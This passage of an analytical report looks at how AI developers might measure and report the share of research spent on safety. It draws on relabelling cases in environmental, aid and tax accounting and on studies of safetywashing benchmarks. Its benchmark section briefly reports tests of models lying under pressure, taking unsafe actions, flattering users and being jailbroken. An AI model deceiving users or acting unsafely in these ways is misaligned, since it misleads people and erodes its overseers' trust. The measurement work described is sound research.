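Security is a difficult case even under the primary-purpose rule. Eurostat leaves out activities that help the environment but mainly serve a company's internal needs, including its safety and security. A strict reader could say that a developer guards its models for the same reason any company guards its trade secrets, and exclude the three units. That would cut a quarter of the primary-purpose total and lower the share to 9 percent. Someone who worries that criminals could steal a model and remove its safeguards would want to include the units.

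Another method gives partial credit by formula. Governments that report foreign aid score each project by whether an environmental goal, such as limiting climate change, was its principal objective, a significant objective or not an objective. De la Fuente and Pizarro note that the European Union then counts 100, 40 or 0 percent of the project's budget toward that goal. For the invented developer, the formula would count all 12 primary-purpose units and 40 percent of the 13 units of preference training and reliability, for a share of 17.2 percent. The developer would not have to guess what it would otherwise have spent. But the 40 percent is a convention, and would be the same whether safety made up a tenth of a project or nine tenths.

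### Defining capability work first

In November 2026, two groups of researchers drew the line by defining capability work, which left safety as part of the remainder. They needed the definition because they wanted to slow the development of frontier AI, which they call pacing, by limiting the compute that companies use to make models more capable.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three conditions for a good definition. Limiting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. It should still work if companies adjust or redescribe their projects to escape it. And it should be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly classify the same project the same way.

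They point out that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does as capability work, meets all three conditions. They prefer a more complicated one because companies could put the rest of their compute into safety, and because outside access to models would spread power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", among other things, but would consider dropping either exemption if it proved too hard to judge.

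Any such definition will misclassify some projects, and Westover and Sheffield would much rather count harmless work as capability work than let capability work pass as safety. Suppose a company may use 20 units of compute for capabilities. If it passes off another 10 units of capability research as safety, it does 50% more than the limit allows, and the limit has largely failed. If an auditor wrongly counts 2 units of real safety research as capability work, the company loses a tenth of its allowance, which is annoying, but the limit still holds. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little computing power as negligible, so theorists working without much compute could work on anything.

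Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draw the line even more strictly in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They define capability compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", including work that also improves safety. Companies would log and classify all their computing jobs and publish the totals in a verified compute allocation disclosure, a regular report that an outside auditor checks. The table shows their illustration of a company's compute before and after it slows down.

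| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

Non-capabilities R&D rises from 4 of 68 units of R&D (about 6 percent) to 11 of 30 (about 37 percent). The amount nearly triples, but its share grows sixfold because the company does much less capabilities research. A reader who saw only the shares would greatly overestimate the growth in safety work.

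These categories settle some cases that are hard to classify elsewhere. Safeguard classifiers have their own category, so nobody needs to decide whether they are research. When a company trains on its customers' conversations, the compute that served those customers counts towards capabilities. The company's internal use of its own models, for example as coding assistants or in tests, has to be divided by the purpose of the work.

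Other cases are unclear. Larsen and Dean list data filtering among the central examples of capability work, since cleaner data usually makes a better model. But a developer might also filter out instructions for making weapons, so that its model can do less. Their two main definitions also overlap. Capability compute has "any" positive effect on capabilities, while non-capabilities R&D has only a minimal one, so an interpretability project that speeds up training by a tenth of a percent fits both. Larsen and Dean admit that it is hard to give a crisp definition. They think the exact wording matters little as long as companies cannot use the exempt compute for large capability gains, and they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

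In the invented 100-unit budget, a rule of this kind would count 88 units as capability work: frontier training, capability experiments, preference training and reliability. The remaining 12 are the same units that pass the primary-purpose test, but under this rule some of them could still become capability work, even though their main purpose is safety. If one unit of interpretability research turned out to make training faster, and the developer used its dangerous-capability tests to improve the next model, only 9 units would be left. Anthropic's 6 percent, which leaves out mixed-purpose work, is closer to this approach than to Eurostat's.

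The remainder isn't all safety work, either. Under Westover and Sheffield's definition, it includes narrow product development, such as redesigning the menus of a chatbot app, which makes the underlying model neither more capable nor safer. To show safety's share, such a report would need a separate line for safety, so someone would still have to define it.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests drawing a narrower line by specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move resources from that research to other uses, such as serving customers. Most ordinary research would not need to be classified, which would avoid many disputes, but this approach would not produce a figure for safety effort.

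### Whether strict rules undercount safety work

Strict rules leave out real safety work. Suppose the invented developer doubles its preference training from 8 units to 16, purely out of concern about harm, which raises its total budget to 108 units. Its safety share rises from 11 to 17.6 percent under the additional-cost rule but falls from 12 to 11.1 percent under the primary-purpose rule, even though the developer has put more effort into safety.

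Environmental statisticians have had the same difficulty. De la Fuente and Pizarro argue that the primary-purpose rule makes the environmental sector look too small. In Europe it comes to about 1 to 2 percent of GDP, which they think is too low given the importance policymakers attach to the environment. That alone is a weak argument, because governments can care a great deal about something and spend little on it. They are more convincing when they point out that much environmental policy now comes from bodies with other main jobs, such as an energy ministry that subsidises wind farms or an agriculture ministry that protects wildlife. An account that leaves out this work misses a large part of what governments do for the environment.

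Their proposed remedy is to include activities with a secondary environmental purpose in the accounts as a separate category with its own lists, so that the primary-purpose figure would remain available. An AI developer could do the same and report, for example, 12 percent for work that is mainly about safety and 13 percent for mixed-purpose work. Readers could then add the two figures or ignore the second.

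The second category needs an outer limit. De la Fuente and Pizarro ask whether ordinary, non-organic farming has a secondary environmental purpose, and whether a factory that uses less energy than its competitors has one. Frontier training raises the same question in AI. A developer could argue that it trains powerful models partly so that its safety researchers can study them, and so classify half of its budget as mixed-purpose. Statisticians handle this problem by agreeing in advance on a list of what counts.

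Companies might also do less of whatever doesn't count as safety spending. If the rule's only consequence is a published percentage, this seems unlikely to reduce work on preference training or reliability much. Customers want models that follow instructions and rarely fail, so developers have good commercial reasons to pay for both. Work that earns nothing depends most on outside encouragement, and strict rules still count it in full.

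The worry is more serious when the rule sets a limit. Suppose the invented developer has to cut its capability work from 88 units to 44. Preference training and reliability together now take 13 units, and any unit cut from them can go to frontier training. The developer will probably keep enough preference training to make its product saleable, but it may drop the part it did only for safety. It has even less reason to keep safety research that has capability side effects but no immediate commercial use. For example, a study of how models represent their goals might also reveal a more efficient way to train them. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, the study would then compete with frontier training for the same 44 units.

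Environmental accounts offer little evidence on how large this effect would be. Statisticians combine a factory's survey answers with others into a national total, so the factory has almost no reason to change its investments, or how it describes them, to fit the definition. An AI developer under a compute limit would have a strong reason to change both.

A regulator could reduce the effect by giving mixed-purpose work partial credit. At the European Union's rate of 40 percent, each unit of preference training would use only 0.6 units of the developer's allowance, so the developer would have less reason to cut it. But the developer could also free 4 units for frontier training by persuading an auditor that 10 units of its ordinary capability research had safety as a significant objective.

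## How relabelling inflates a reported figure

A developer can raise its reported safety share without changing anything its researchers do. It can count more activities as safety, divide by a smaller total, or measure when the share is high. Researchers in other fields have estimated that about a third of the aid projects rich countries marked as climate-related clearly had nothing to do with the climate, and that roughly a quarter of the research spending Chinese firms reported under a tax incentive was probably relabelled. A similar estimate for AI developers would need item-by-item records, which the developers keep private.

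### Six ways to raise the share

The invented developer has a research budget of 100 units, 12 of which are mainly for safety. Each row of the table changes how the developer reports its work, but not the work itself.

| Change to the report | Calculation | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 ÷ 100 | 12% |
| Count preference training and reliability as safety | (12 + 13) ÷ 100 | 25% |
| Leave frontier training out of the total | 12 ÷ 50 | 24% |
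| Charge a tenth of frontier training to safety, because safety researchers study the resulting models | (12 + 5) ÷ 100 | 17% |
| Count by team, and move the reliability team into the safety department | (12 + 5) ÷ 100 | 17% |
| Report only a quarter with little frontier training | 3 ÷ 17.5 | 17% |
| Report a pledge of 20 units as if the developer had spent it | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |

The single-quarter row assumes that frontier training takes 5 units that quarter instead of its usual 12.5, and that everything else is spread evenly over the year.

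The developer can also combine these changes. If it counts everything with any safety benefit, it has 25 units of safety work. If it then leaves the 50 units of frontier training out of the total, those 25 units become 50 percent of what remains. It could defend both steps, since preference training does make a model safer and a big training run is arguably production rather than research. Real developers would probably gain less from the second step if they left out only their final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that those runs use 10 to 23 percent of R&D compute, and removing that much would raise a 12 percent share to between 13 and 16 percent.

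OpenAI's pledge is the closest to a documented case of widening the category, because the company later described the pledge's purpose more broadly. But OpenAI says it always meant the broader purpose, and the pledge's 20 percent figure did not change.

Anthropic's two figures, 6 percent of all R&D compute and 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research, show how much the choice of total can matter. This is not relabelling, because Anthropic named both totals, but a less scrupulous developer with the same records could have published only the 12 percent figure.

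A developer could inflate its reported safety figure through the way it divides shared costs, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect. Safety researchers need models to study and engineers to keep the chips running, and a company could divide those costs by chip-hours, by headcount or by a guess at who benefits. Neither OpenAI's pledge nor Anthropic's measurement shows a developer choosing a method to inflate its figure, but only someone with the internal accounts could tell.

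Companies often reorganise teams, usually for reasons unrelated to reporting. When most of OpenAI's existing alignment team joined Superalignment, anyone who judged by team names would have mistaken some old work for new effort. The merger is documented, but outsiders do not know whether OpenAI counted the existing work towards its pledge, so they cannot tell whether relabelling inflated the reported effort.

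The choice of period matters most for a developer whose training runs come in bursts. Anthropic reported a single week, so it could have picked a flattering one, but nothing suggests that it did.

The documented example of treating a pledge as spending comes from the Center for AI Safety, not from OpenAI, which made the pledge. The Center read OpenAI's announcement and wrote as though the new team already had its compute. By Kahn's account, most of that compute never arrived.

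### Toxic waste that disappeared on paper

The US Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is a public register of what industrial plants do with their toxic waste. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Plants above a certain size report separately on each listed chemical to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the data. Reports are due by 1 July for the previous calendar year, according to the EPA's *2021 TRI National Analysis* (2023).

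The register gave executives a strong reason to report lower numbers, because newspapers and campaigners used it to list the worst polluters. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) says that executives who responded to the register mainly wanted to be off the list the next time it came out. The law also let plants estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and choose among several estimation methods.

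Reported toxic releases fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999. *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998) presents a Hampshire Research Institute telephone survey of plants that had reported large changes. Natan and Miller separated real changes, such as a new process or lower production, from changes on paper.

In a typical paper change, a plant might report recovering a solvent as on-site recycling one year, then call the same activity "in-process recovery" the next. Plants did not have to report in-process recovery, so the solvent no longer appeared in the plant's figures. The EPA's instructions did not define the term, as Graham and Miller note, so each plant could decide what counted.

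Graham and Miller write that paper changes accounted for half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994. But Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, summarise the same survey as showing that real changes in operations and production explained over 90 percent of the reductions in releases.

The two summaries probably describe different quantities. Waste includes everything a plant recycles, treats, burns for energy or releases, and in 1999 manufacturers released only about a tenth of it. Miller worked on both the survey and the later article, so she is unlikely to have confused the two quantities. If so, paper changes were rare where the figure measured chemicals leaving the plant, and very common where it depended on what the plant called its own recycling. The share of effort that goes to safety similarly depends on what a developer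 calls its own work.

Even a real reduction can happen without any effort to pollute less. A plant that lost customers and made fewer goods would also have reported less waste, and the survey would have counted the change as real.

### Broad labels in energy and aid

A company can also relabel without moving an item, by putting different activities under one attractive name and leaving readers to guess the proportions. Global Witness, a campaign group that owned Shell shares, accused the oil company of this in its *Complaint requesting an investigation into apparent greenwashing by Shell plc* (2023), which it sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

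From 2022 Shell reported a separate segment called "Renewables and Energy Solutions", which had previously been part of its gas segment. In 2021 these activities took $2.4 billion of Shell's $19.7 billion in capital spending, or about 12 percent. But they included trading and marketing natural gas, along with hydrogen, carbon credits and carbon capture. Global Witness found from a disclosure Shell made under European Union rules that $288 million, or 1.5 percent of capital spending, went to wind, solar, and installing and maintaining renewable technology.

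The complaint does not show that the difference of about $2.1 billion went to gas. Some of it presumably paid for hydrogen or carbon capture, and Shell objected that the European figure left out joint ventures and other low-carbon activities. The true share for renewables could therefore be well above 1.5 percent, but outsiders could not calculate it because Shell did not publish a breakdown of the segment.

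Some readers took the label at face value. Global Witness pointed out that after Shell announced the segment, the *New York Times* described the planned $2 billion to $3 billion a year as spending on wind, solar and other clean power. BP also put gas and low-carbon energy in one segment, but it named both in the title and gave separate figures for 2021, $3.18 billion for gas and $1.56 billion for low-carbon energy.

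Shell denied misleading anyone. Aberdeen Business News' *Global Witness lodges greenwashing complaint against Shell to US financial regulator* reports Shell's reply that its quarterly and annual reports define the segment as including the gas activities. The regulator declined to comment to Insurance Journal (2023). Shell's reply is a fair defence against the charge of hiding the gas, but readers cannot learn from a definition how much of the money went to it.

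Global Witness also argued that Shell could easily have been more specific, because one executive ran renewable generation and another ran a portfolio dominated by gas and trading. Checking for similar divisions would be useful at AI developers too. If a developer's managers set separate budgets for interpretability and instruction-following, the company can hardly claim it can't report them separately.

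Governments face a similar temptation with foreign aid. In 1998 a committee of donor countries at the OECD introduced a marker for aid projects that help limit climate change. Each donor decides which of its own projects get the marker. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, checked these decisions for 21 donors, using a database of 636,962 projects from 1995 to 2008.

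Donors had marked 10,414 projects as climate-related. The Michaelowas searched the project descriptions for words connected with climate policy, then read the matches to remove irrelevant ones. They also rechecked 8,854 marked projects that had not come up as relevant in their search. They sorted the marked projects as follows.

| Content of the marked projects | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly climate-related | 4,321 | 41% |
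| Description too thin to tell | 2,867 | 28% |
| Clearly not climate-related | 3,226 | 31% |

Belgium applied the marker to a "Love movie festival", Switzerland to earthquake safety, and Spain to uniforms for park guards in Central America. Belgium also marked a project on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which looks much more like a hurried official's mistake than deliberate mislabelling. The United States marked nearly all its wildlife protection projects.

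Donors also missed 12,238 projects that had some connection with climate. Whether donors overstated their climate work as a whole depends on what counts as climate work. The marker officially covered only efforts to limit climate change, and the Michaelowas found 6,052 such projects, far fewer than donors had marked. Including projects that help people adapt to climate change raises the total to 16,559, which is far more than donors had marked. The OECD's guidance added to the confusion by mistakenly mentioning adaptation in its explanation of how to score a project.

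Carelessness and confusion do not seem to explain all the errors, because the errors were also connected with politics. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found that when green parties' share of seats in a donor's parliament was one percentage point higher, the share of projects with the marker was about 0.1 points higher, whatever the projects contained. That difference is notable because donors marked only about 1.6 percent of projects in total. A plausible explanation is that governments with greener voters had more to gain from a high figure. Left-leaning governments wrongly marked fewer projects, perhaps because they did more real climate work. However, the political models explained at most about 15 percent of the variation, and a correlation across countries cannot show what any particular official intended.

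Later checks have found similar problems. Germanwatch, a German environmental group, confirmed the earlier result when it examined the newer marker for adaptation projects, and suggested rushed coding, unclear definitions and political motives as possible causes. But most of the follow-up work on adaptation has been small, and Neumann-Noel (2022), in *Climate Aid Reporting*, describes several of the studies as covering short periods and individual cases. The Michaelowas' numbers should therefore not be applied to today's climate aid without a new count.

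### Research spending at Chinese tax thresholds

Chinese tax records provide the most precise evidence, because companies could get a large tax cut by reaching a sharp threshold. Under a programme called InnoCom, a company that spent a high enough share of its sales on research and development (R&D) could qualify for a lower tax rate, which from 2008 was 15 percent instead of the standard 25 percent. The required share was 3 percent for large companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 6 percent for small ones. Companies also had to meet other conditions, such as employing enough graduates.

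Suppose a large company has sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 20 million and R&D spending of 8.7 million, or 2.9 percent of sales. If it relabels 0.3 million yuan of office costs as research, it reaches 3 percent and, provided it meets the other conditions, saves 2 million yuan in tax. Its total expenses and profits stay the same.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied tax returns from about 300,000 manufacturers a year between 2008 and 2011. They first counted how many companies reported each level of R&D. Companies clustered just above the threshold for their own size group, but not above the thresholds for other groups. Large foreign-owned companies did not cluster before 2008, when they already had low tax rates. After a reform ended that privilege, they also clustered at 3 percent.

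Crowding alone does not prove relabelling, because a company might hire more scientists to reach the threshold. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues used a feature of Chinese accounting. Companies record R&D under administrative expenses, along with costs such as office equipment, business travel and administrators' salaries. If a company moves some travel costs into R&D, its reported R&D rises and its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount.

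In the tax returns, other administrative expenses dropped suddenly at the thresholds, by 0.8 percent of sales among large companies, 1.3 percent among medium-sized ones and 1.4 percent among small ones. For the large companies, the drop equalled about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. There was no such drop away from the thresholds, and companies did not seem to manipulate their sales or other kinds of cost.

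Companies chose whether to take part in the programme, so the size of the drop alone does not measure how much relabelling the programme caused. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company weighs the cost of real research against the cost and risk of relabelling, and fitted it to the tax data. They estimated that relabelling made up 24.2 percent of reported R&D on average. The programme also led companies to do more real research.

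They also acknowledge that the drop may have innocent explanations. Some companies may really have cut office costs to pay for research, and others may have started counting research they had overlooked.

The method could work for AI developers too. If the invented developer's safety work rises from 12 to 17 units while its preference training falls from 8 to 3, an auditor should ask whether five units of preference training were just relabelled as safety work. The auditor can ask this only if the company also reports preference training, because a single published percentage for safety would not show the fall.

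### Rewards, discretion and weak checks

In each of these cases, an organisation stood to gain from putting items in a favourable category. The Chinese companies paid less tax, the American plants dropped off a list of polluters, and the aid agencies could please voters. Shell, if Global Witness is right, looked better to investors who worry about the climate. The people who classified the items worked for the organisation that stood to gain, and the rules gave them a lot of discretion over which category to choose.

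Some of these systems had outside checks, but they mostly didn't test the classification. The EPA made more than 3,200 inspections in the inventory's first five years and fined 683 plants for failing to report, according to Currie and Schmieder. Such inspections were unlikely to catch a plant that filed on time but renamed its recycling. The agency also telephoned the plants with the largest changes each year, which could catch a large relabelling but probably not many small ones.

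China went further and required a special audit of every company that applied for the lower tax rate. Its tax authority also kept records of invoices between companies, which made it difficult to invent an expense. But a company that relabels a flight as research has a real invoice for it, and Chen and colleagues note that a single audit may not reveal that the flight had nothing to do with research. An auditor who confirms that an AI developer used a million chip-hours faces the same problem, because the total does not show what the chips were used for.

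AI developers have an incentive to relabel work as safety and the discretion to do it, and outsiders cannot yet check individual projects. For now their reward is a better reputation, which makes their situation closer to the aid agencies' than to the Chinese companies'. A firm target would strengthen the incentive considerably. Some researchers have proposed that developers devote a third of their R&D to safety, and the invented developer could report 50 percent without reassigning any researchers or chips. The Chinese results suggest that such a rule would produce some real safety work as well as some relabelling, though the proportions could be very different from those in China.

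### When categories change for good reasons

A change of category is not evidence of bad faith, because categories also have to change when the work changes or when people learn to measure it better. In 1994 the American pulp and paper industry adopted new methods for estimating its methanol emissions, and some plants' reported emissions rose tenfold. This made the industry look worse, although only the estimates had changed.

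Sometimes a reported figure changes because the reporting rules change for everyone. OMB Watch's *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions* points out that the fall in total reported pollution that year came mainly from new reporting standards for mining. Without them, the total would have risen slightly. The mines had not relabelled anything on their own initiative, but anyone who compared the two years' totals would have wrongly concluded that pollution had fallen.

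AI research changes faster than mining. A developer that starts running safeguard classifiers needs somewhere to record their cost, and a technique developed to improve a product may later prove useful for detecting deception. If the company could never revise its categories, its safety share would gradually become a less accurate measure of its safety work.

Readers can still compare years fairly if the developer also applies the new definition to earlier years. Currie and Schmieder did something similar with the toxics data by using only chemicals and industries whose reporting rules had stayed the same from 1988 to 1999. Suppose the invented developer reports 12 percent one year and 25 percent the next, after deciding to count preference training and reliability. If it recalculates the first year under the new definition and gets 25 percent, readers can see that the share has not grown.

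## Measures that are harder to relabel

A company can easily inflate its safety share because the figure depends on which work the company calls safety. A measure is harder to inflate this way if it relies on a physical or dated record that would be expensive to fake, such as a chip log or a release date. It also helps if the company has to set the rules before the reporting period begins, and if renaming a team doesn't change the result.

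Few measures have all of these properties. Chinese companies, for example, had dated invoices for the travel they relabelled as research.

### Scores on safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. Safety benchmarks measure results rather than effort, so scores don't depend on which team did the work. Outsiders with access to a model can often run the benchmarks themselves. But if a safety benchmark really measures general ability, a developer can raise its score by training a bigger model and then present the gain as progress on safety.

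Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this problem, in *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* They started by giving each of 26 chat models a single score for general ability. They collected the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects like mathematics, common sense and medicine, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. A model's capability score is a weighted sum of its rescaled results *z*:

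capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

The weights *w* come from principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighting that makes the models' scores differ most. This single score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the 12 sets of results. It ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. This rank correlation is 100 percent if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, and Ren and colleagues treated correlations below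 40 percent as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising stronger models | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Coping with questions chosen to fool older models | ANLI | 81.5% |
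| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to get round safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. Training compute predicted the TruthfulQA ranking about as well as the capability score did, at 83.1 percent. A developer that announces a better TruthfulQA score as a safety advance may therefore only have trained a bigger model.

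Benchmarks with similar names can give opposite results. BBQ has a second set of questions in which the text states the facts, so a model only has to read carefully. Scores on this set had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability. These questions were meant as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind has reported the result as a safety metric.

The scoring formula also affects how closely a calibration measure tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent confidence, while another is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common formula, adds roughly *p*(1 − *p*) to the calibration error, where *p* is how often the model is right. Lower scores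 are better, so the more knowledgeable model gets the better score, 0.09 against 0.24. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a formula that measures calibration error alone had a 20.1 percent correlation.

The most useful benchmarks for judging a developer's effort are probably those on which more capable models tend to score worse. If a developer only made its models bigger, they would probably become more sycophantic, so an improvement suggests that somebody worked on the problem. Good scores on the weapons benchmark are harder to interpret, because a model can also do well by having little knowledge of any subject.

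### Whether the correlations reflect past safety work

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarised the study on LessWrong in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, and a reader called shash42 objected to the method in the comments. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers may have given newer models more safety training. A high correlation could then reflect when the safety work was done, even if capability by itself does nothing for safety. The reader added that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation artificially by choosing more models that had received safety training.

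Adam Khoja, a co-author who posts as adamk, largely agreed. He replied that the correlations do not show causes, that they depend on the choice of models and benchmarks, and that they may not hold for future models. He defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow, and thought the method worked best on models trained with the same mix of techniques.

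Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. Among these models, the correlation between benchmark scores and capability was 69.7 percent for TruthfulQA and 80.4 percent for GPQA. Developers do most of their safety training after this stage, so the timing of that training cannot easily explain these results.

Khoja made a separate point about the variance of scores in reply to another reader, nostalgebraist. Suppose scores on a benchmark rise exactly in line with capability, but only from 50 to 53 between the weakest model and the strongest. The correlation is 100 percent, yet a safety technique that adds 20 points would still stand out, so the benchmark would be hard to use for safetywashing. This is a good reason to look at the spread of scores as well as the correlation, but it doesn't answer shash42's objection.

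### Later tests of safety benchmarks

Later research supports the main finding and shows that researchers can design benchmarks to avoid the problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from knowledge. The researchers asked a model a factual question neutrally, then put it in a situation that rewarded a false answer, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answer. Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 87.3 percent for accuracy and −59.9 percent for honesty. A developer could still game the honesty score by training its model to dodge questions, because evasive answers do not count as lies.

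*PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' tendency to take unsafe actions and reported only a weak link with general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was among the most capable models and also among the most prone to unsafe actions.

In the broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related, positively or negatively, to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks for the same safety concept. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model, behaved more like a measure of reasoning than of bias. The findings held for models from before October 2024 and for later ones, so they are not limited to the older models that Ren and colleagues tested.

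Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In one of these, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are safe or unsafe. Because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 (2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527) on the benchmark's main measure. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all of them could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

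Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. Across seven models, doing well on one part of R-Judge seemed to go with doing badly on another safety benchmark (a correlation of −0.64), but the relationship disappeared across 18 models (+0.02). Eight of the 26 models in Ren and colleagues' paper come from the Qwen 1.5 family, so the paper's individual percentages are rough as well.

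Even a benchmark unrelated to capability may test only a narrow part of safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent test only for risks that researchers had already defined. It also found that 79 percent rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, under which a rude answer and a recipe for nerve gas each count as one failure.

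Benchmarks are fairly cheap to run. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on advanced chips, which would cost roughly $1,600 to $3,200 at the rental prices Denain and Wu assumed, plus staff time. But a high score doesn't show how much a developer spent.

### Staff time from sampled work records

Staff time includes thinking and writing, which the share of compute used for safety doesn't measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies use automatic time-tracking software to record how researchers divide their hours. The proposal is mainly meant to track how much time people still spend overseeing AI systems as those systems take over more of the research, but the same records could show how much time goes to safety.

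After the year ends, an auditor could pick working days at random instead of tracking everybody all year. The auditor would look at the calendar entries, code changes and experiment records for each day and classify it under rules the company published beforehand. Because the company wouldn't know in advance which days the auditor would pick, it would have to falsify a large part of its records to be sure of changing the result.

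Suppose the auditor samples 400 days and classifies 12 percent of them as safety work. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 400), or 3.2 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 9 and 15 percent. That is precise enough to show that a company claiming 25 percent is overstating its share. Detecting a rise from 12 to 13 percent between two years would require a sample of more than 8,000 days for each year.

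Sampling protects against renamed teams, because the auditor looks at what people did. It works less well against a company whose researchers describe capability experiments in safety terms from the start. A company could also assign its least experienced people to safety without lowering its measured effort, because an hour counts the same whoever works it.

Hours also become a weaker measure of effort as AI systems do more of the work. If AI tools double what capability researchers get done in an hour but hardly help safety researchers, the gap in work done grows even when the split of hours stays the same. Chan and colleagues suggest surveying staff about how much the tools help, which would let a company compare its safety teams with other teams.

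The main drawbacks are the time auditors must spend and the privacy researchers lose. Chan and colleagues note that companies would still have to develop the tracking software and deal with privacy concerns, and that some measures may be suitable only for auditors or government officials to see. Counting the people in each team takes far less time and intrudes less on privacy, but a company can change that number by redrawing its organisation chart.

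### A fixed list of activities

Statistical offices measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each month. A developer could similarly publish a list of safety activities in advance and report what it spends on those same activities every year. In the invented 100-unit budget, spending on a list of alignment research, interpretability and dangerous-capability tests comes to 5 units. If the developer later counts preference training as safety work too, the total for the list is still 5.

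The list of work that counts as safety has to be specific. A company could put almost any experiment under "alignment", but it would have more trouble fitting other work under "testing before release whether each new model can help with biological weapons". It could still do the listed work less thoroughly, or neglect useful work that isn't on the list.

Fixed lists also go out of date. Chan and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, doing so well that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. A developer that kept running them to maintain its total would learn very little. It could instead revise the list and report totals for both the old and new versions for a year. If the old list comes to 5 units and the new one to 8, readers know that the extra 3 come from the revision.

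This measure takes little work once a company has given each activity a code in its accounts, though somebody has to check that staff use the codes correctly.

### Restating earlier years

Definitions will change anyway. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard that most large companies use to calculate their emissions, a company that tracks its emissions over time compares them with those of a base year. It must recalculate the base year's emissions if it finds a large error or significantly changes its structure or methods, for example by buying another company, outsourcing a polluting process or improving its calculations. Ordinary growth does not require a recalculation. A company that sells a power station therefore has to remove that station's emissions from its base year, so it cannot present the sale as a cut in emissions.

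The same rule would work for a safety share. Suppose the invented developer, with 12 units of safety work out of 100, buys a small laboratory with 10 out of 20. Its share rises from 12 percent to 18.3 percent (22 out of 120), though nobody is doing more safety work. If it adds the laboratory to its base year too, the share is 18.3 percent in both years.

AI developers already do something similar with test results. According to the change log in the system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026), which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark on 22 September because it had set up the original test wrongly. OpenAI also updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions, so readers can compare later models with Astra on the same tests.

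Under the Protocol, each company decides how large a change must be to count as significant. A developer might set that threshold high, or split one change of definition into several that each fall below it, so a good rule would add small changes together. A developer might also pick a base year in which a huge training run made the safety share unusually low. Using the average of several years as the base would make this harder.

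Restating costs little if the company has kept records of individual projects. If it kept only the totals, it can't restate at all.

### Several definitions at once

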